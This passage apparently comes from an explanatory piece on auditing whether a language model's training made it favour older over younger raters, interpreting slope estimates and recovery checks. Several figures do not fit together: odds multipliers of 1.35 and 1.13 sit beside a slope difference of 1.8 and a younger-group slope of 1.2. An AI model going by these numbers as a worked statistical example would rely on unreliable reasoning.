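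Before training, the slopes were almost the same, so the starting model didn't noticeably favor either group. The next row shows what training added. With younger raters' support held constant, ten more points of support among older raters multiplied the model's odds of taking a side by 1.35. The same increase among younger raters multiplied the odds by 1.13. The difference between the two slopes is 1.8, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

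The recovery rows are a check on these slopes. When the younger group's true slope was zero, the estimate averaged 0.1, so rater noise is unlikely to explain the 1.2 in the real results. The other rows show that the method isn't biased toward older raters when the true slopes are equal, and doesn't produce a spurious slope for either group when the model follows neither.

An auditor could report that the model became more responsive to both groups during training, especially to older raters. That wouldn't be evidence of unequal treatment if older raters made up 60 percent of the original pool, because the estimates are consistent with slopes in a ratio of 2 to 3, the same as the groups' shares of the pool. If the developer had recruited equal numbers from each group, the auditor would have good reason to ask why the slopes differ.
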